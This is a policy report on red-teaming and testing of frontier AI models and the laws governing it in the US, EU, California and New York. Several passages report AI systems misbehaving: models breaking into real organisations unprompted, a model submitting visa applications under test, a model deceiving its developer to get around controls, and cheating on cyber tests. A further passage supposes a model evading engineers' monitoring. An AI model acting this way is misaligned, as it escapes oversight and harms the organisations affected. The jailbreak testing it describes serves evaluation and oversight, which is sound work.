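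Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for clients, has published one of the few direct comparisons of open-weight and closed models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test of six models in September 2026. People wrote 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, using 20 tactics to get the models to comply. Another AI model counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

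The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44 per cent of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the two best stayed under 1 per cent, or at most 18 prompts. Closed models may therefore differ greatly, and a customer can't assume that a model is well defended just because it is closed.

The 44 per cent figure may come from an unusually permissive model rather than a typical one. Oathout and colleagues call the model the leading open-weight one in their summary, but later describe it as the one that scored highest on the test, meaning that it produced the most violations. Each prompt was a single request, so the test does not show how well the closed models would resist someone who kept trying. The test also left the open-weight model's refusals in place, so a user who removed them could expect more help than the figure suggests.

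Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it benefits when readers conclude that models need more of it. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test, especially because Scale's summary does not name the six models. The general finding is still plausible and fits CAISI's results for GLM-5.2.

Oathout and colleagues conclude that closed models should refuse less in some cases. Most people who ask for help with computer security are developers, students or defenders. If a closed model won't explain how to scan a network for open entry points, the defender loses help and the attacker moves to a more permissive model. Scale therefore also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

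This argument is strong for basic techniques, which open-weight models can already explain. It is weaker for the most advanced attacks, because an attacker who switches to an open-weight model gets a less capable one. If only the newest models can carry out an attack and a closed model refuses to help, the attacker may have to wait several months for open-weight models to catch up. Defenders can use that time to find and repair the weakness the attack would exploit.

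## The United States: voluntary testing and the bills to replace it

xAI could release Grok 4 without the test results it had promised because the promise was voluntary. US federal policy on testing has relied on promises of this kind for most of the time since 2023. The one exception was a duty to report test results, which lasted less than 15 months.

### The 2023 commitments and the Biden order

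In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made commitments at the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders red-team new models before release, publish reports on what the models could and could not do, and reward people who reported flaws. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

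OpenAI and Anthropic have done some of this, and now publish long system cards and run bounties. But three of the seven, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, have suspended outside researchers' accounts, which can discourage people from looking for flaws.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made some reporting compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government how those models performed in red-team tests and what they had done about the results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when President Trump returned to office. He rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

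The order is weak evidence for either side of the argument about a mandate. It required developers to report their tests but largely let them decide how thoroughly to test, so a company that had barely tried to break its model would have had few problems to report. The reports went to officials, not the public, so outsiders can't tell whether the government learned anything useful from them.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

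Trump signed his own order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government networks, including through a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and releasing patches. Section 3 covers model testing in three clauses.

Clause (a) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

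These benchmarks evaluate capabilities, so they don't test the model's safeguards. They also cover only one kind of danger. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, although CAISI might test it for biological risks under its separate agreements with developers.

Under clause (b), developers who choose to take part can ask the government whether a model is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to select those partners.

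Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 March and wants to give it to some banks and hospitals on 1 April. It asks for an assessment, and the NSA's director finds that the model is covered. The developer can then give the government access for most of March while officials help decide which banks and hospitals get the model first. It can also decline at any of these points, and because 30 days is a maximum, it can offer only two days of access. It is less clear how the window should work for a model that goes straight to the public, since the clause counts back from the release to partners.

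The clause does not say what happens if testers find a model alarming. Officials could use the time to patch government systems or warn a power company, which seems to be much of the purpose. They could also ask the developer to wait, but the order gives them no power to require it.

Clause (c) bars reading section 3 as authority for any compulsory licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model. The clause limits only that section, so it does not stop the government from intervening under other powers. American developers therefore face a voluntary test with no formal consequences, but the government has already used a separate directive to make Anthropic withdraw access to two models.

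The Congressional Research Service raises practical problems with the order. A review might be too short to find the risks that matter. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about their training data and red-team results, which gives them a reason to stay out. Federal systems would hold sensitive details about models in one place, where foreign spies would want to get them. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

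### A framework the public could not read

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the benchmarks and the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said the details were final, Reuters reported (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google too.

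The developers could therefore learn something about the tests, but the public could not. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. These reasons are weaker for the rest of the framework, since publishing the length of a typical review or the number of companies taking part would not help anyone cheat.

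In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for giving the NSA's director authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The criticism slightly overstates the director's role, since three agencies develop the benchmarks together, but one official does make the final decision.

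Such mistakes are quite likely. The cheating that AISI found in its own cyber tests could also occur on a classified benchmark, where far fewer people would be able to notice it. An error that understated a model's abilities would be especially serious, because the developer would never receive a request for early access.

The Federation proposes that research centres working under long-term federal contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, check the evaluation standards, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who know the subject. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners,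 because early access to a powerful model is valuable and nobody outside government can see why one company gets it and another doesn't.

This would be an improvement, though it would cause some delay. The centres would be independent of developers but not of the Defense Department, which funds much of their work and would appoint them as assessors. They could catch a technical error more easily than they could challenge a decision the department wanted.

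### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

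The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems unprompted, as several had done during tests that summer.
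- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But the signatories wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps". The companies that made the 2023 commitments had also expected regulation to replace those commitments eventually.

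Rugaber and colleagues point out that signatories were already taking some of these steps. Anthropic, for example, had METR reviewing its risk reports. An auditor with real access would be a bigger change at Google, Meta and xAI, which in 2025 promised little outside review in their safety frameworks.

The auditor may not get that access. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the auditor clause and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would profit if the White House insisted on accredited firms, but the question is a good one. Under the terms as Mascellino describes them, an auditor could probably just confirm that monitoring software was running and that staff had dealt with its warnings, without trying to break a model. Such an audit could miss a jailbreak that a red team would find quickly.

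The board committee may also be less independent than it sounds. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and could replace directors who tried to hold back a release. A committee can still be useful there, because directors who receive a written warning can't later claim they weren't told.

Critics doubted that companies would restrain themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". But OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, which shows that a developer will sometimes stop without a law. Yet OpenAI made that decision itself, and the accord allowed it to resume the rollout without anyone else's approval.

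### From signing to deadlines

Trump soon set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to lead the government's work on AI. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named as its heads Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who is one of three vice chairs. The commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that publicly claimed an audit it had never commissioned might face action under existing law, even though the accord has no penalty of its own.

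The task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, writes that the task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it at once. Its leaders warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", but did not name a punishment.

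The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

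A planned reporting system may be the most useful part of this work. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a channel for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If it works, officials would no longer have to wait for a company to publish a blog post. The channel would still depend on companies noticing incidents, and Anthropic had failed to notice its own for months.

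On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines for the accord's promises. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report.

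These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the auditors may start work a month before the standards they are meant to check exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no deadline requires the auditors to finish. A company could meet every date and still release several models before its auditor reached a conclusion about any of them.

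### The bills in Congress

On the day of the accord, Senate opponents blocked a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. It provided for an AI Safety Board, incident reports and 45 days' access to models, compared with a maximum of 30 days in Trump's order. Forty-five days would allow thorough capability tests and perhaps one or two rounds of attack and repair like those AISI ran with OpenAI.

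The bill's incident reports resemble what the task force requested from companies two weeks later. The main difference is that Warner's version would have been law, so it would have continued even if a later president lost interest.

Senate leaders were negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state laws on AI.

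The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz later said he would like a role for "independent judges". The choice of tester matters for a bill that lets the government stop a release, because a court would want to see the evidence. A private tester hired by the developer might be slow to supply evidence against its client, but if the government ran the tests, people might suspect that politics had influenced the result.

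The bill could also cover few companies. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to fall under it. If that list is right, the bill would not cover xAI. Even if it did, a duty to prevent catastrophes would probably not have required anyone to check whether Grok would undress people in photographs.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has taken no part in those talks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes six principles of her own that she released on 7 October. Under them, NIST would write standards for frontier models, including open ones. Government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers had met the standards. Developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report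 serious incidents.

A committee aide suggested dividing the testing by subject. Government experts would test for biological and nuclear weapons risks, which requires classified knowledge, and outside groups might test for deception and escape from test environments. This roughly matches the testing that AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo Research already do by invitation. The principles do not specify penalties, but the aide said these could be civil or criminal.

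The table compares the measures adopted since 2023 with these last two proposals.

| Measure | Who tests | When | Who sees the results | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, July 2023 | Staff and outside experts | Before release | The public, through company reports | No set consequence |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Mainly the developer | Around training and release | The government | Developer reports its fixes |
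| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies, for cyber skills only | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Agencies, and others "as appropriate" | No set consequence |
| Accord, September 2026 | Company teams and an external auditor | During training and use | A committee of the company's board | Company fixes the problem |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | In dispute | Probably before release | Unsettled | Government may block release, subject to the courts |
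| Cantwell's principles | Government and outside testers | Continuously | The public sees risks and fixes | Possible civil or criminal penalties |

Less ambitious proposals would also affect testing. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, sponsored a bill with Cantwell's support that would make CAISI permanent by law and direct it to write voluntary testing standards. The bill would impose no requirements on developers, but it would make it harder for a president to close CAISI. In the House, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers security tests of frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

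By early December 2026 none of these proposals had become law. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats are due to take control of the Senate that month, so Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that gave their draft much of its influence, and Cantwell may return as chair of the Commerce Committee.

A bill would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. On the morning of the accord he promised to "never stifle" the technology. A bill that only turned the accord's four layers into law might have the best chance of getting his signature, since he has already signed a text that allows for such a law. But it would let the companies choose the tests, and the government still could not stop a release.

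## Legal duties in the European Union, California and New York

Congress has not passed a law on testing frontier models, but the European Union, California and New York have laws that affect it. Only the EU directly requires developers to attack their own models. The two states require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and disclose how much outsiders took part in assessing each model.

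### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate those models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

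Systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm from a highly capable model, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. Under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, officials presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries this risk. This threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's order and applies regardless of the developer's revenue.

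Article 55 doesn't specify how many testers a developer needs, how long they should work or what attack success rate is too high. But its "state of the art" standard gives officials grounds to object to a token effort, and its documentation duty should give them a record to examine.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, did not postpone enforcement of the duty. It delayed separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The amendment also added the ban on "nudification" tools.

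### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The requirement to use outside testers comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Article 55 does not mention them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the Code's chapter on safety and security. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide to the Act, signing is optional, and a company that does not sign can demonstrate compliance by other means.

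A signatory must have qualified, independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the developer must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. AISI and CAISI have had this kind of access, but private testers usually get less. In return, the evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

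One of two exceptions lets a developer do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply with the Code. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. The exception spares developers from repeating expensive tests after every small update, but an updated model can lack a protection that its predecessor had. For example, a comparison of abilities might not have revealed the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra.

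The other exception covers a developer that makes reasonable efforts but cannot find a qualified evaluator. This will sometimes happen, because qualified evaluators are scarce in some fields, but the exception also gives a reluctant company a reason not to search hard.

The Code's first draft gave the government a larger role. The Decoder reported that the draft called for enough independent testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". In the final version, the developer is responsible for arranging the evaluation.

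The Commission's list of signatories to the Code includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers red-teaming. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It still has to comply with Article 55, but it has not accepted the Code's rule on outside evaluators.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, but have to publish at most a summary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with California, where the developer has to publish its report.

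### Enforcement in Brussels

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, fine developers and order them to correct faults. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million.

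The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

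On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). CAISI has no comparable power. But the Commission would need strong evidence to justify withdrawing a popular model, because doing so would disrupt many businesses.

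It may struggle to gather that evidence. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AISI spent three months on OpenAI's biological safeguards alone, and a unit of 36 could probably do only a few examinations that thorough at once.

The Commission also depends on hearing about problems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). OpenAI had disclosed the break-in 12 days before the Commission's powers took effect.

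### California: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" but contains no general duty to red-team. The framework must describe how the company assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the danger and how it uses third parties to check both.

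The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a promise to red-team becomes enforceable once the company publishes it. But the law sets no minimum, which gives companies a reason to make vague promises. The state can check whether a company kept a promise that outside experts would attack every model for at least 200 hours, but it can check almost nothing if the company promised only to "engage third parties where appropriate".

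A company can also rewrite the promises in its current framework, but it must publish any material change, such as removing a limit, and a justification within 30 days. The limits that xAI dropped had appeared only in a draft, which probably wouldn't count as a framework.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Large developers must also summarise in it their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it has removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

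If the law had been in force in July 2025, xAI would have broken it by releasing Grok 4 with no public document. But xAI could have complied with the requirement to describe the involvement of outside evaluators by stating that there was none.

SB 53 covers a narrower set of dangers than the European law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Grok's alteration of photographs to undress people would fall outside this definition.

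The law probably wouldn't cover the bomb plans that GAO obtained either. A homemade bomb isn't clearly among the listed weapons, and the law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, as the plans apparently were.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Claude's break-ins at real organisations physically hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so Anthropic probably did not have to report them under this law. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but the state would still have to show that the deception materially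 increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Smaller companies with frontier models must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the section on fines applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Who checks the reports

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The 2030 start date was meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The audits would have checked whether companies followed their own safety protocols, so they would not have had to include red-teaming. Legislators dropped the requirement before the bill became law.

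In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the omission, warning that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The worry is reasonable, because an official who reads only a company's summary is unlikely to notice a test that the company left out.

Under California's SB 53, a developer can't use a contract to stop employees who handle safety risks from telling the attorney general about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. This whistleblower protection should cover many in-house red-teamers. But it applies only to employees, so a paid outsider under a non-disclosure agreement, such as a member of OpenAI's red-teaming network, may not get it.

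Audits may return in California through executive action. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials in September 2026 to speed up a new system for independently auditing the safety of AI models.

### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's and capped the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

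The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the duty to disclose outside evaluators' involvement. It also has no separate duty to red-team. Unlike SB 53, it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, which could make it harder to satisfy the law with a few general sentences.

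New York also sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that a critical incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Anthropic took months to find some of its break-ins. Even if they had counted as critical incidents, this deadline would not have revealed them sooner, because the 72 hours would have started only after Anthropic noticed them.

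New York's main addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services, which large developers will pay for. These developers must file a statement with the office naming their major owners and contacts, and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. It can also write rules, including further reporting requirements. If the industry's transparency reports are uninformative, the office may be able to demand more without waiting for the legislature.

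New York's AI oversight office is still small. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). A week later the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, despite President Trump's attempts to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules.

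The table sets out the main differences.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Duty to attack the model | Yes | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Only if the developer's framework promises it |
| Outside testers | Required of Code signatories, with exceptions | Developer discloses their involvement | Developer discloses their involvement |
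| Usual deadline for incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Duties in force | August 2025 (enforceable from August 2026) | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### Colorado's abandoned defence

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It offered companies a legal defence if they found a violation through methods such as red-teaming, fixed it, and also followed a recognised framework for managing risk, but it did not require them to red-team. A company would therefore have benefited from finding its own faults, whereas under a pure disclosure law an embarrassing finding mostly hurts the company.

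Colorado's 2024 Act will never take effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Its approach will therefore go untested. The new law concentrates on transparency and consumers' rights when software influences important decisions about them. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

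### One release under three laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a chatbot model using 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer has signed the European Code and plans to release the model in Europe and the United States on 1 February 2027.

In December the company's staff attack the model and record what they find, as Article 55 requires. Neither exception in the Code applies, so the company also brings in an outside laboratory and gives it a version of the model with few safeguards. Sharing the model for evaluation doesn't count as deployment under the California and New York laws, so no public report is due yet. The laboratory finds a universal jailbreak that gets the model to give useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, and the company adds a filter that blocks it.

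The company does not need anyone's permission to proceed. It sends its report to the AI Office, whose staff could ask questions or test the model themselves but may be busy with other models. In New York, it files its ownership statement and pays its share of the office's costs. In California, it checks the release against its own framework, in which it promises that staff will run biological tests and says that outsiders "may" take part. Staff have run those tests, so the company has kept its promise, and it would have done so even without the laboratory.

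On 1 February the company publishes a system card that satisfies both states' laws. It describes what the model is for, which catastrophic risks the company assessed, a summary of the results and how far outsiders were involved. Two sentences on the laboratory might be enough to comply. The company could not write that the laboratory had found nothing, because both laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It might be able to write that outside testing "informed improvements to our safeguards", without disclosing how long the laboratory worked or how serious the jailbreak was.

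The public would learn much more from the laboratory's own report, but none of the three laws requires the company to publish it. The AI Office could demand the underlying documents.

Suppose that in March the model deceives the company's engineers during ordinary work, evading their monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The company must report the incident to New York within 72 hours of discovering it and to California within 15 days. Both reports are exempt from public-records requests. The incident would first appear in official publications in January 2028, as part of an anonymised summary.

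If the model were trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations, it would still fall under Article 55, but neither California nor New York would treat it as a frontier model, however capable it was. The company would still have to test it under EU law, and there might be no published account of the testing for Americans to read.

If a company kept its model out of Europe, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, the EU's direct duty to test would probably not apply. The California and New York laws would still require a report, because under both, giving a model to any third party to use counts as deployment.

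### Signs of an effect so far

The clearest effect of these laws is at xAI, which updated its safety framework to comply with SB 53 two days before the law took effect. By November 2025, after Article 55 had begun to apply and Newsom had signed SB 53, xAI was already publishing its system cards more promptly. The laws could explain the timing, but so could the public criticism xAI had faced over Grok 4's late card.

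There is less evidence that xAI's testing improved where it was weakest, because the Grok images began to spread the same week as the update.

Any effect of the laws is harder to detect at OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies were publishing system cards and inviting outside testers before the laws applied. The California and New York legislatures wrote into their laws that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. If the laws work as intended, companies that had been disclosing little should change the most.

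The laws have given developers a common template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical company could write one document that draws on both the European Code and SB 53. A shared template should make frameworks easier to compare, but a company can adopt the headings without testing its models more rigorously.

It is too early to judge the European and New York laws. The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 for only four months, and New York's law has not taken effect. California's has been in force for almost a year, but the state's first summary of incident reports is not due until 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch reports that Illinois also has a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

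In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a comparison of eight developers against the Code's rules on outside evaluators. It could serve as a baseline because it predates the Commission's enforcement powers. Repeating it in late 2027 would show whether companies that had rarely admitted outside evaluators had begun to do so. Meta's results would be especially informative, because the company is bound by Article 55 but never accepted the Code.

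## The arguments for and against a mandate

The existing laws are still new, so the dispute over a mandate relies mostly on argument and on research into how companies test in practice.

The debate over a mandate does not simply set companies against critics. In September 2026, technology executives were asking for regulation while the president and Congress were in no hurry to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for such a federal requirement.

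President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred to rely on the companies. When a reporter asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Johnson praised the industry's plans for internal and external review and did not commit to legislation.

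### Developers already test

A better argument for self-regulation than the executives' character is that developers have a commercial reason to test. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) says a key incentive for developers to red-team is proving to customers that their models are safe. OpenAI told the US standards agency in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) that it hired outside experts and published their main findings so that others could build on them. Few people in the field object to external red-teaming in principle. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98 per cent of respondents agreed, at least somewhat, that leading labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

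Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, doubts that companies would follow the principle if it conflicted with profit. He asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves or maximise the value of their shares. But a company about to sell shares also has a strong reason to avoid a scandal.

The commercial motive for testing is weakest when the victims aren't customers. A bank that loses money to a prompt injection can change supplier, which gives the supplier a reason to test. The women whose photographs Grok altered had no contract to cancel, and the product's users were the people requesting the pictures. Most victims of an engineered virus wouldn't be customers either. Defenders of voluntary testing can answer that victims may sue, but that relies on liability law, which is already a form of compulsion.

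### Methods change faster than rules

Some developers told Ofcom that a prescriptive standard could "lock in" one approach while the field was still new. Their concern was reasonable, because a rule written in 2023 around people typing questions into a chatbot would have missed the instructions hidden in web pages that AI agents now read.

*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, by the policy think tank IAPS, suggests that guidelines should specify the desired outcome and leave the technical method open. For example, a law could require a model to withstand 100 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak by a skilled team with good access, using any method. Roll Call reports that under Maria Cantwell's principles, the government would update its standards as risks change.

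Industry has also asked for more guidance. Feffer and colleagues read the public comments sent to the standards agency in response to President Biden's order and found that even companies with red-teaming experience wanted concrete advice. At a workshop described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a speaker on the industry panel wanted clear legislation to standardise rigorous testing.

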